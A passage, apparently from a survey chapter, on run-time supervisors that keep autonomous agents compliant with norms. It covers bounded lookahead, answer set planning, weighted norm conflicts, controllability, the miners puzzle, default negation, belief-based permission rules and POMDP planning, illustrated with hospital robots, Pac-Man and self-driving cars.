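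Planning for the whole future takes too much computation while the agent is running, so the supervisor limits its lookahead horizon to k steps. The agent carries out the first action of the plan, or the first few, and then the supervisor plans again. With k = 1, the hospital robot still enters the narrow corridor. With k = 2, the supervisor finds that the second action may have to be a violation and sends the robot the other way. If the corridor were ten steps long, the supervisor would need a longer horizon to detect the bed.

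A k-step fix is also stricter than the deletion procedure in one respect, because it is a fixed sequence of actions that has to work whatever the environment does, called a conformant plan. Suppose the wide corridor ends in two doors, and the robot must not use one of them because a doctor is treating a patient behind it. The robot can see which door that is when it arrives, so it can always comply. But no sequence of actions chosen at the junction is certain to go through the permitted door, so no strict fix would include the corridor. Replanning after every step lets the robot choose its door after looking, but the supervisor may already have turned it away from the corridor.

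### "Can be avoided" and "cannot happen"

Adam and Eiter write the planning problem in answer set programming, which is also used for the normative narrator. Their running example is a game called Gardener, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a target cell. Some cells contain plants or frogs, which die if the agent steps on them. The frogs move at random. The agent has learned to take the quickest route, and the new norm forbids killing.

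One part of the program guesses a sequence of moves for the agent and works out where they lead. The other part guesses how the frogs move. The plan must avoid violations however the frogs move. A rule that forbids the agent and a frog to be on the same cell would not ensure this, because the solver looks for any combination of guesses that satisfies the rules. It would approve a plan that walks the agent straight at a frog as long as the frog could jump out of the way.

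To check every movement of the frogs, Adam and Eiter use a method called saturation:

1. The solver guesses a plan and one way for the frogs to move.
2. It derives "ok" for each step up to which the agent has not met a frog.
3. If the plan is "ok" to the end, the solver derives a special statement, "sat", and adds all the other possible frog moves to its set of statements.
4. An answer set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set also satisfies the rules. If the frogs could move in a way that gets one killed, that movement produces a smaller set without "sat", so the enlarged set is not an answer set.
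5. A last rule throws out every set that lacks "sat".

The plans that remain are safe however the frogs move. If no plans remain, the program can mark individual steps as "bad" and look for the plan with the fewest bad steps.

### What the longer horizon achieved

Checking every frog movement takes time, so Adam and Eiter encode only a window of radius r around the agent. The table shows averages for grids of 100 by 100 cells. A quarter of the cells are walls, and the grids contain either 1,000 plants, or 250 plants and 250 frogs.

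| Horizon and window | Plants killed, grids without frogs | Time per step | Plants and frogs killed, grids with frogs | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 11.2 | – | 4.00 and 2.80 | – |
| k = 1, r = 3 | 6.0 | 0.18 s | 2.02 and 1.24 | 0.28 s |
| k = 4, r = 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 s | 0.96 and 0.78 | 0.47 s |
| k = 6, r = 3 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 0.86 and 0.64 | 1.44 s |
| k = 6, r = 5 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.02 and 0.66 | 6.53 s |

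Looking four steps ahead prevented many of the violations that a one-step check let through. With frogs, looking six steps ahead instead of four tripled the computing time for a small gain. The larger window then made planning more than four times slower without saving any more animals, and it took 55 seconds to start up. When the agent carried out two steps of each plan before planning again, the average time halved and the number of kills hardly changed.

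The Pac-Man tests covered 1,000 games per setting. According to Adam and Eiter, Neufeld's supervisor is equivalent to their method with a planning horizon of k = 1 and a window radius of r > 2. In the two-ghost maze that Neufeld also used, planning further ahead made no visible difference to compliance. With r = 5, a vegan Pac-Man ate about 0.01 ghosts of each kind per game whether it planned one step ahead or six.

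The benefit was clearer in a larger maze with four ghosts, where the unsupervised agent ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81% of its games. With r = 5, the supervised agent ate 0.09 ghosts per game and won 78% of its games with a one-step horizon, and ate 0.03 and won 88% with a six-step horizon. It may still have eaten some ghosts because some traps take more than six steps to close. Computing a fix took at most 54 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for the game.

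The third test used a simulated computer network. A router with room for 18 packages had to delete news items within 10 time steps and keep government content for at least 20. It normally discards whatever has gone unrequested the longest. Over five scenarios, three-step fixes reduced violations of the news norm from 5,290 to 370 and violations of the government norm from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in one scenario, where more government content arrived than the cache could hold. The share of requests served from the cache fell in only one scenario. Adam and Eiter compared the fixes only with a router that ignored the norms, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

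### How far ahead is far enough?

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study this question for systems in which a supervisor can disable any transition. Their supervisor is a "guard", a function that takes the history so far and returns the states the system may enter next. A good guard prevents all violations, does not restrict compliant behaviour and always allows at least one next state.

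In one example with six states, the system can move from state 0 to state 1 or state 4. State 1 leads only to state 2, which leads only to state 3, which violates the norm. State 4 leads to state 5, where the system can stay forever without a violation. A guard at state 0 has to look at least three steps ahead to see that moving to state 1 leads to a violation.

A guard that already has a list of the hopeless states, here 1, 2 and 3, needs to look only one step ahead. Alechina and colleagues show that a list of prohibited successor states is always enough for norms that only rule out certain states. The deletion procedure produces such a list, so a designer can do the long search in advance and the supervisor needs only a quick check at each step. For some norms about the order of events, however, the guard must look ahead by the length of the longest path that never repeats a state.

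No horizon is long enough to show that a duty without a deadline has been violated. Suppose a robot has to clean a ward at some point. A guard that makes it clean immediately enforces the norm, but also rules out cleaning tomorrow, which would comply just as well. A guard that always lets the robot wait may let it wait forever. Alechina and colleagues conclude that a guard can enforce such norms, but never perfectly. Adding a deadline solves the problem because there is then a definite moment at which the duty fails.

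### Weighing norms over time

Some norms are impossible to obey all the time, and a planner then needs a way to choose how to break them. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, express norms in linear temporal logic, much as restraining bolts do. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot in a two-room flat with a human who keeps making messes. It has four norms, each with a weight:

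- always keep the rooms clean (1);
- don't talk to humans while they are speaking (5);
- don't get damaged (200);
- don't injure humans or allow them to be injured (40,000).

Earlier planners searched for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying every norm. Here that probability is zero for every policy because the rooms will not always be clean, so this criterion would rank all policies equally.

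Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend norms at a price. Here too, an automaton tracks each norm. At each step, the robot picks an ordinary action and also decides for each norm whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though that moment had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight:

violation cost = Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

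The planner looks for the actions with the lowest expected cost. It can hand this set of actions to another algorithm that pursues rewards, so it could serve as a filter. With γ = 0.99, the robot made these choices:

| Situation | Cost of each option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot and will evaporate in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Wait |
| Broken glass, and the robot can't warn the human | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuum |
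| Broken glass, and the human is on the phone | Interrupt, then leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupt |

The 5,001 is the sum of 1 for the dirty room and 40,000 × 0.125 for the chance that the human walks in. The robot accepts guaranteed damage to itself to avoid a one-in-eight chance of an injury, because an injury is weighted 200 times as heavily.

The last choice depends heavily on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor for ever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. At γ = 0.996, with the same flat and the same norms, it would be 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. Without discounting, though, a norm that the robot has to suspend for ever would carry an infinite penalty.

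The planner also needs all the transition probabilities as input, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. In the four scenarios, it handled four norms in two rooms.

### Plans with penalties

Other planners keep penalties separate from the agent's goals. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) attach penalty points to the rules of a policy language that already has defeasible rules and priorities. In their traffic example, a self-driving car gets 2 points for rolling over a stop sign and 3 for entering a closed road. The planner adds up the points for every rule a plan violates and lists those rules.

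The car has two modes. In an emergency it minimises travel time first and penalties second, and otherwise it does the reverse. On one journey, the emergency plan took 30 time units and incurred 15 penalty points, because the car drove past a "Do not enter" sign and broke the speed limit on every stretch. The ordinary plan, which included a stop for a school bus, took 67 time units and incurred none.

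With the emergency ordering alone, the car would incur any number of penalty points to save one unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan therefore assign a special high penalty to breaking the rules about pedestrians and school buses, and forbid any plan that incurs it. In one emergency test, an earlier planner drove through a crossing while people were on it, and the new one stopped. But the new plan also approached that crossing at 85 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 25, because the penalty for speeding is at most 3 points. The hard constraint forbids failing to stop for pedestrians, but not driving towards them so fast that stopping is difficult.

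The planner took under half a second to find a plan in a simple domain of nine rooms, about 4 to 5 seconds in most of the traffic scenarios, and 13 to 19 seconds when the car could choose among eleven speeds. Each time covers planning a whole journey, which the car could do before setting off. The planner also had the pedestrians' crossing times in advance. On a real road, the car would have to predict these times and plan again when a prediction was wrong.

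Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, score goals and norm violations on a single scale. In a version of their earthquake example, running the hospital is worth 25 and setting up the camp 18, while building a shelter too soon after a tremor carries a penalty of 5. A plan that achieves both goals and breaks this norm scores 25 + 18 − 5 = 38, so it ranks above a compliant plan that only runs the hospital. This suits an adviser that shows people their options. In a supervisor, it would bring back the problem of penalties in the reward, because the agent could break any norm for a valuable enough goal.

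### Events that the supervisor cannot forbid

A supervisor can't realistically disable every transition. For example, it can forbid a robot to enter a corridor, but it can't prevent a bed from being there. Control theorists call events that the supervisor can't disable uncontrollable. A requirement is controllable if no uncontrollable event can break it while the agent is following it. The maximally permissive supervisor enforces the controllable version of the requirement that leaves the agent the most freedom.

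Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, in *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus*, define this supervisor for agents that follow a program with open choices. They take the complete runs of the program that satisfy the requirement, find every set of these runs that stays within the requirement whichever uncontrollable events occur, and combine those sets into their union. The result always exists and is unique.

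The maximally permissive supervisor considers complete runs, so it allows a step only if the agent can still finish its program afterwards. The filter based on W does not require this, because W includes any state in which the agent can stand still for ever without a violation. If the hospital robot were allowed to wait at the junction, for example, it could stay there for ever and never deliver the sample.

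A supervisor that checks each action separately can lead an agent into a dead end. Suppose the hospital robot can either give the sample to a porter or get into a lift and press the button. The lift may then go to the laboratory, or it may stop at a restricted floor that the robot would have to cross, which is forbidden. The check allows the robot to get into the lift because doing so causes no uncontrollable event. It then blocks pressing the button, which could lead to the restricted floor, so the robot is stuck in the lift. A formal example in the paper has this structure. Banihashemi and colleagues add a search that allows an action only if the agent can be sure of completing its task from there. With this search, the robot gives the sample to the porter.

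The agent may also lack a fact it needs. Suppose one of two lifts, A or B, is in service mode and may carry the robot to a forbidden floor. The supervisor should allow only the other lift. The original "offline" theory produces one supervisor for each possibility, but a robot that doesn't know which lift is in service mode can't tell which supervisor to obey.

Banihashemi and colleagues replace them with a single "online" supervisor that relies only on what the agent knows at the time. It treats an action as uncontrollable unless the agent knows it is controllable. If the robot can first read a notice showing which lift is in service mode, the supervisor allows it to do so and then take the other lift. If the robot has no way to find out, the supervisor allows neither lift, even if the robot is 99% sure that lift B is safe.

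## What is permitted when the facts are uncertain

When a supervisor can't see the whole state, "permitted" can mean two things. An action is permitted given the true state if it violates no norm in that state. It is permitted given the evidence if the norms allow it in light of what the supervisor knows. If every sensor reports an empty room and a hospital robot goes in and wakes a patient, the entry was forbidden given the true state but may have been permitted given the evidence. An action can also be permitted given the true state but forbidden given the evidence. For example, the supervisor of Banihashemi and colleagues forbids a safe lift if the robot is only 99% sure that it is safe.

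### Facts or evidence?

Most norms are about facts. A ban on entering occupied rooms applies even when an agent's sensor shows an occupied room as empty, because entering would still wake the patient inside. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) use the term "objectivism" for the corresponding view of duty, the view that one ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown.

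Nobody has all the facts when deciding how to act. G. E. Moore replied that people may still be justified in calling an action right if it is probably right. Kolodny and MacFarlane object with the case of a driver at a blind crossing on a country road. Another car is very unlikely, so speeding through is very probably the best choice given all the facts, but the driver should still slow down. If the only possible hazard were a mud puddle, and it were equally unlikely, the driver could reasonably speed through. The driver therefore has to consider how bad each outcome would be, as well as which action is probably best.

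The rival view, subjectivism, ties duty to what the agent knows at the time. A filter has to work more or less this way, because it must permit or forbid entry before the robot opens the door. Someone who reviews the log afterwards can often find out whether the room was occupied, and needs that fact to judge whether the filter's information was any good. An auditor who always accepted "the sensor reported an empty room" as a justification would never discover a bad sensor, though blaming the filter for every bad outcome would push its designers towards a robot that never enters a room.

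### The miners puzzle

Kolodny and MacFarlane test both views on a puzzle that goes back to Donald Regan and Derek Parfit. Floodwater is heading for a mine with two shafts. All ten miners are in one shaft, but the rescuers don't know which, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. The table shows how many miners each action saves.

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 |
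| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers clearly ought to block neither shaft. If both locations are equally likely, this saves nine miners, while blocking a shaft saves five on average. But there is also an argument for blocking one:

1. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.
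4. So either the rescuers ought to block A, or they ought to block B.

The first three statements all seem true, yet the conclusion demands an action that risks all ten lives.

An objectivist accepts the conclusion, since one of the shafts is in fact the right one to block. Moore's reply does not help, because the rescuers are certain that, given all the facts, another choice is better than blocking neither shaft. A subjectivist rejects at least one of the first two statements and says that the rescuers ought to block A only if they know that the miners are there.

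Kolodny and MacFarlane object that subjectivism can't explain advice. Suppose an adviser who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser disagrees with them, even though they drew the right conclusion from their own evidence. A subjectivist could reply that the advice becomes true because hearing it gives the rescuers new evidence. But if they have good reason to distrust the adviser, they don't gain that evidence, and the adviser can still sensibly believe that they ought to block A.

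It is tempting to say that "ought" has two senses, one for facts and one for evidence. A second adviser shows that two are not enough. This one doesn't know where the miners are but understands the mine's hydrology:

- If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal off A, so all the water will go into B.
- If they block A, the sandbags will give way and half the water will go into each shaft, drowning one miner.

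The adviser tells the rescuers to block A because that is now the only way to be sure of saving nine. This advice fits neither all the facts nor their own evidence.

A supervisor often has information that the agent lacks but doesn't know all the facts, so its designer has to decide whose evidence determines what is permitted. The supervisor should use all the evidence it has, including whatever the agent sends it. For example, if a robot's camera shows an empty doorway but the ward's booking system, which only the supervisor can read, lists a patient, the supervisor should stop the robot from entering.

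### Where the argument goes wrong

Kolodny and MacFarlane keep all three premises and reject the inference. They treat an "ought" as true or false relative to an information state i, the set of possible worlds consistent with the known facts. A function d selects the best worlds in i, and "ought p" is true if p holds in every world in d(i).

Which worlds are best depends on i. While both locations are possible, the best worlds are those where the rescuers block neither shaft. If i contains only worlds where the miners are in A, the best are those where the rescuers block A. The phrase "if the miners are in A" narrows i in this way for the rest of the sentence, so the first premise is true. But even if the miners are in fact in A, i still includes worlds where they are in B, because the rescuers don't know where they are, so it doesn't follow that the rescuers ought to block A.

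This means giving up modus ponens, the step from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", as a generally valid rule. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports a fairly broad consensus that a better account of logical consequence avoids this, but then offers a new counterexample to the rule. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, separates the attack on modus ponens from the claim that an "ought" is always relative to a body of information, and a supervisor's designer needs only the second.

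Another solution is to treat "if … ought" as a single operator, O(block A | in A). The fact that the miners are in A then doesn't by itself imply a duty to block A. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject this as an account of ordinary language, since it would be miraculous if all known languages happened to use the same idiom. Their objection doesn't apply to a designer, who can define an operator however they like.

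The supervisors discussed so far would handle the puzzle badly if their norm bases contained only the two conditional duties. The Pac-Man supervisor's prover couldn't prove which shaft the miners are in, so neither duty would apply. Since no norm would forbid blocking a shaft, the supervisor would let the rescuers block one on a guess.

An answer set solver could reproduce the faulty argument. Given "the miners are in A or in B", it would produce one answer set for each location. If a duty to block either shaft implies a duty to use the sandbags, both answer sets contain the duty to use the sandbags. A supervisor that enforced whatever holds in all answer sets would then make the rescuers block a shaft. For this case, the norm base needs a further rule whose condition refers to the evidence, such as "if the location is unknown, block neither".

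### When a missing fact counts as good news

A supervisor can also go wrong because a fact is missing and a rule treats its absence as reassuring. One example is the rule by which the taxi of Neufeld and van Berkel may treat its home as a safe place:

¬floodrisk ∧ atHome → atSafety

Here ¬ means default negation, which holds whenever the program can't derive the statement that follows it. "No flood risk" therefore holds whether the program has a report that the area is dry or no report at all.

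Imagine that the taxi is at home when a hurricane starts and the flood-warning service has gone down. The supervisor would reason as follows:

1. There is a hurricane, which counts as an emergency, so the taxi must be at a safe place.
2. The program can't derive "floodrisk", so ¬floodrisk holds.
3. The taxi is at home, so it is at a safe place and has fulfilled its duty.

Judging from the published rule, the filter would not flag staying put as a violation, even if the water was already rising. Neufeld and van Berkel report no such failure, and in their simulation a labeller supplies the facts at every step.

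Their logic also has explicit negation, written ∼, which holds only if the program can derive that the statement is false. With ∼floodrisk in the rule, home would not count as safe until the taxi had a report that there was no flood risk. Without that report, staying at home would violate both the duty to be at a safe place and the duty to head for one, so the supervisor would send the taxi through the hurricane to the shelter, which would be more dangerous than staying if the house was dry all along.

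Default negation isn't always lenient. In a rule that forbids entering a room unless the program can derive that it is empty, a missing fact keeps the robot out. The effect depends on whether the negated statement helps to establish a permission or a prohibition, so the designer has to check each rule separately. It is also possible to write a rule for ignorance itself:

atHome ∧ ¬floodrisk ∧ ¬∼floodrisk → O(checkWarnings)

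This rule obliges the taxi to check when the program can derive neither that there is a flood risk nor that there isn't.

### One room and one sensor

Logic alone can't express how strong the evidence is. For that, the supervisor needs a belief state.

A hospital robot wants to deliver a package to a room. The room is occupied with probability 0.3, and entering an occupied room is forbidden. A microphone at the door reports "quiet" with probability 0.2 if the room is occupied and 0.9 if it is empty. If b is the probability that the room is occupied, Bayes' rule gives the new probability b′ after a "quiet" reading:

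b′ = 0.2·b / [0.2·b + 0.9·(1 − b)]

The numerator is the probability that the room is occupied and the sensor reports "quiet". The denominator is the total probability of a "quiet" reading. Starting from b = 0.3, the first reading gives

b′ = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63) ≈ 0.087

A second "quiet" reading lowers the probability to about 0.021, and a third to about 0.005. If the first reading had been "noise", the probability would have risen to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77.

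These figures assume that nobody enters or leaves between readings and that the readings are independent given the state, meaning that once we know whether the room is occupied, one reading provides no information about the next. Real sensor readings often aren't independent in this way. If the patient is asleep, for example, the microphone may report "quiet" every time. If the second reading always repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.087, but the supervisor would wrongly calculate 0.021. Uncertain arguments that share a source cause the same error.

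### Four rules of permission

The supervisor still needs a rule that turns the probability into a verdict. The three criteria from the corridor example can do this, and so can a rule that relies on the most likely state:

- **No possible violation:** permit an action only if it violates no norm in any state with a probability above zero.
- **Most likely state:** permit whatever the norms permit in the most probable state.
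- **Threshold:** permit an action if its probability of violating a norm is at most 5%.
- **Expected violation cost:** permit the action with the lowest expected cost of violations.

For the last rule, suppose the norm against entering an occupied room has a weight of 10, and staying outside makes the package late, which violates another norm with a weight of 1. The penalty is then 10b for entering and 1 for staying outside. The table shows whether each rule permits the robot to enter.

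| Rule | No reading (0.3) | One "quiet" (0.087) | Two "quiet" (0.021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible violation | No | No | No |
| Most likely state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5% threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Expected violation cost | No (3 against 1) | Yes (0.87 against 1) | Yes (0.21 against 1) |

The first rule never permits entry, because the sensor sometimes reports "quiet" when the room is occupied. After ten "quiet" readings, the chance that someone is inside is about one in eight million, but the robot still has to stay out. The rule works only if some observation can completely exclude a violation.

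The most-likely-state rule lets the robot enter before it has listened, although three in ten such entries would violate the norm. What the rule permits also depends on how the designer divides up the states. If the room is empty with probability 0.4 and contains only a patient, only a nurse or only a visitor with probability 0.2 each, "empty" is the most likely state even though the room is probably occupied. A supervisor can use this rule by accident if it receives only the most probable label from an image classifier and applies the norms as if that label were certain.

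The threshold does respond to evidence, but it treats minor and grave violations alike, as in the corridor example. The result also depends on what counts as one action. If two rooms each have an independent 4% chance of being occupied, the robot may enter one and then the other. But if "deliver to both rooms" is a single action, its risk is 7.8% and the supervisor forbids it.

The expected-cost rule also needs a weight for doing nothing. If lateness violated no norm, staying outside would have an expected cost of zero and entering would always have a higher one, so the robot would never go in and the rule would be as restrictive as the first. The expected-cost rule can also be sensitive to small errors. If the sensor missed an occupant 25% of the time instead of 20%, the probability that someone was inside after one "quiet" reading would be 0.106, the expected cost of entering would be 1.06,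 and the rule would no longer permit the robot to enter.

The miners case is a harder test. If any miner's death counts as a violation, the first rule and the threshold both rule out all three actions. Choosing the action with the lowest probability of a violation is worse. The rescuers would block a shaft, because that has a 50% chance of killing anyone, while blocking neither is certain to kill one miner. If the rescuers thought A was 51% likely, the most-likely-state rule would have them block A, with a 49% chance that everyone drowns. Minimizing expected cost gives the right answer, since blocking neither kills one miner and blocking A kills about five on average. Under this rule, the rescuers should block A only once they are more than 90% sure that the miners are there.

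Expected cost is therefore the best general rule of the four, if somebody can defend the weights. It also shows which weights a threshold assumes. In the room example, the robot may enter if b is below the cost of staying out divided by the cost of a wrongful entry, so a 5% threshold is correct if a wrongful entry is 20 times as bad as a late package. A hospital that doesn't want to calculate costs at every door could use this ratio to set a separate threshold for each norm.

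Whichever rule it uses, a supervisor that permits entry when the probability of a violation is 0.021 will be wrong about once in 48 entries, even if its model is perfect. Each of these entries violates the norm given the true state and should be logged. If the logged violation rate is one in ten, the sensor model or the assumption of independence is probably wrong.

### Norms that refer to beliefs

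A designer can write the uncertainty into the norms instead of adding a rule of permission on top of them. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) provides a language for this. "Doxastic" means "concerning belief". In the paper's notation, B c means that the agent believes c, and B̂ c means that the agent considers c possible, that is, it doesn't believe that c is false.

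Their example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. The car ought to move right to let it pass, but there may be a cyclist on that side. Two prohibitions look similar:

- F(right | B cyclist): do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist.
- F(right | B̂ cyclist): do not move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

If the car does not know whether there is a cyclist, only the second norm forbids it to move. Here the wording of the norm makes clear how to treat this uncertainty, whereas in the taxi's flood rule it depended on the type of negation. The logic also distinguishes a prohibition that applies to the car from one the car believes applies, since the car may not know the norm.

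For cases where norms conflict, Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight and look for the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. They calculate this total in two ways. The objective count uses the actual facts. The subjective count takes the worst case among all the situations compatible with the agent's beliefs. In one version of the example, the norms refer directly to facts, failing to make way has a weight of 1, and moving right when there is a cyclist has a weight of 2:

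| Decision | Cyclist present | No cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A car that can't tell whether there is a cyclist should stay in its lane, even though moving right would have been objectively best if there was no cyclist.

Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because they consider a simple average unjustified when the compatible situations may not be equally likely. Their method always produces a recommendation, unlike a ban on every possible violation, but it ignores how likely the worst case is. With the weights in the table, a car that minimised the expected weight of its violations would move right unless a cyclist was more likely than not. Under the worst-case rule, the robot in the room example would stay outside after any number of "quiet" readings, because none rules out an occupant. If lateness weighed more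 than a wrongful entry, it would go in without listening.

The two counts agree under two conditions, which Engesser and Ciabattoni call locality and truthfulness. Roughly, locality requires that the agent's beliefs determine which norms apply and whether a decision violates them. Truthfulness requires that the agent have no false beliefs about the fixed facts, though it may have no belief about some of them.

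To meet the first condition, they rewrite the car's norms. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. A car that knows nothing about cyclists then commits no violation by staying in its lane, by either count of violations. But if there is no cyclist, the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car. The rewritten norms no longer treat this as a violation, so the counts agree partly because what they measure has changed.

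Such norms are useful for a filter because it can always determine whether they apply. An auditor would still need the original norms about ambulances and cyclists to find out how often the car held up an emergency vehicle because of something it didn't know. The paper proves its results mathematically and leaves implementation and experiments to future work.

### Ranking actions by their expected value

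Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, derives duties from the expected results of actions. The system, called deontic action model logic, gives each possible world a number for how desirable it is. An action model then describes which worlds remain possible after each available action. The value of an action is the average over the worlds that the agent would still consider possible, with each world counting equally:

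E(a) = (sum of the values of the worlds that remain after a) / (number of those worlds)

An agent ought to perform an action under a condition φ if φ holds afterwards and no available action has a higher average.

In the miners example, the model starts with six worlds, which combine the two possible locations with zero, nine or ten miners saved. Blocking A leaves two worlds, one where the miners are in A and all ten survive, and one where they are in B and none do, so the average is 5 survivors. Blocking B also gives an average of 5. Blocking neither leaves two worlds with nine survivors each, for an average of 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

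The logic gives the right verdict, but in it the puzzle's first premise, "If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A," is false. By Cignarale's formal definition, the condition only has to hold after the action and doesn't affect the averages, so blocking A still averages 5. An adviser who wanted to use that conditional would need a different definition.

Counting all worlds equally is harmless in the miners puzzle, where the rescuers have no idea which shaft the miners are in. In the room example, it would keep the probability of an occupant at 0.5 after every "quiet" reading, because no reading eliminates a world. Cignarale plans to add probabilities in future work.

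### Is there a duty to find out?

After one "quiet" reading, the 5% threshold still bars the robot from entering the room. It does not require the robot to listen again, although one more reading might settle whether it may enter. A rule that only defines which actions are permitted gives the robot no reason to do anything but wait.

In Engesser and Ciabattoni's language, an obligation can depend on a belief but can't require one, so there is no way to write "the car must know whether there is a cyclist". A designer could make looking an action and oblige the car to look whenever it can rule out neither possibility:

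O(look | B̂ cyclist ∧ B̂ ¬cyclist)

The language allows a norm that requires the car to look, but the decision problem fixes the agent's beliefs about its surroundings in advance, so looking would fulfil the duty without changing what the car may do next.

Without a duty to check the facts, an agent can avoid norms about beliefs by staying ignorant. A car that must keep left only if it believes there is a cyclist can avoid that requirement by never checking for one. Under the stricter norms, a car that never checks for an ambulance never has to make way for one. In both cases the car complies with every norm, much like an agent that avoids a norm by making sure it doesn't apply.

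Cignarale's logic can represent actions that provide information, but none of the three actions in the miners model reveals where the miners are. Another example in the paper derives a duty to inform someone else. Alice has to treat a patient with one of two drugs. The first almost always works, but never in patients with a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time whether or not the patient has the allergy. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has it, so the first drug averages 50% and she ought to choose it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells Alice, Alice ought to choose the second drug, so Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to tell her.

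The derivation depends on the condition that Alice ends up knowing about the allergy, which happens only if Bethany tells her. Without this condition, Bethany's two options tie on the published values. Whether she speaks or stays silent, she considers two worlds possible, one where the treatment is worth 0 and one where it is worth 40. Both options average 20 because the calculation assigns no value to information itself.

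The same gap appears if Alice can test for the allergy herself. At even odds, testing first and then choosing the right drug would average about 70, compared with 50 for giving the first drug immediately. But the test doesn't treat the patient, so it scores nothing at the step where Alice runs it. A planner detects the gain only if it compares whole sequences of actions and lets later choices depend on what the agent has observed.

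## Planning with norms under partial observability

To compare sequences of actions like Alice's test and treatment, a planner needs a model of what the agent will observe after each action. Researchers usually use a POMDP.

### From states to beliefs

A POMDP keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP and adds three things:

- a set Ω of observations;
- observation probabilities Z(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o when action a leads to state s′;
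- an initial belief b₀, which gives the probability of each state at the start.

In the room example, the states are "occupied" and "empty", the observations are "quiet" and "noise", and the robot can listen, enter or leave. The robot can't see the state, so its policy assigns an action to each belief. After every step, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, allowing for any change its action made to the state.

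If R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, the expected immediate reward at belief b is r(b, a) = Σ b(s) · R(s, a). The most the agent can expect in total from b onwards is

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ · Σ Pr(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

The second sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. This sum accounts for the value of information. Listening brings no immediate reward, but it can be worthwhile because a "quiet" reading and a "noise" reading lead to different beliefs with different best actions.

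A norm can enter this calculation in three places:

- As a restriction on actions. The maximum runs only over the actions that the norms permit at belief b, such as those with at most a 5% chance of a violation.
- As a penalty in the reward. The planner subtracts a weight w from R(s, a) whenever action a violates a norm in state s.
- As a bound on the whole plan. The planner looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those for which Pr(any violation | π, b₀) ≤ δ.

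### The room as a planning problem

Suppose the rewards are 10 for delivering the package, −1 for each reading, −100 for a wrongful entry and 0 for leaving. To keep the calculation short, we also assume that the robot leaves at the first "noise" and that there is no discounting. As before, the room is occupied with probability 0.3.

| Plan | Expected value | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | −20 | 30% |
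| Leave | 0 | 0% |
| Enter after one "quiet" | −0.1 | 6% |
| Enter after two in a row | 2.90 | 1.2% |
| Enter after three in a row | 2.62 | 0.24% |

For the plan with two readings, the calculation goes like this:

1. The robot always pays for the first reading, and it pays for the second with probability 0.69, so listening costs 1.69 on average.
2. It gets two "quiet" readings with probability 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.579, so the delivery is worth 5.79.
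3. The room is occupied and both readings are "quiet" with probability 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012, so violations cost 1.20.
4. The total is 5.79 − 1.69 − 1.20 = 2.90.

With the penalty alone, the robot listens twice and accepts a 1.2% chance of a violation. If that chance is limited to 1% over the whole plan, the robot must listen a third time, which lowers the value to 2.62.

A 5% threshold on each action permits entry after two "quiet" readings, when the probability of an occupant is 2.1%. The threshold alone gave the robot no reason to listen, but a planner will accept the penalty for two readings to reach a belief at which the robot may enter. The risk is 2.1% at the moment of entry but 1.2% over the whole plan, because in 42% of deliveries the robot hears a noise and never enters. A 2% limit would therefore block the plan if it applied to the entry and allow it if it applied to the whole plan,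 so a hospital that sets such a limit has to specify which it means.

Bounds on whole plans can also produce strange behaviour. If the planner may choose at random, it can meet the 1% bound exactly by stopping after two readings in 79% of deliveries and taking a third in the rest. This plan is worth 2.84, more than always taking three readings, but it gives some patients less protection than others purely by chance.

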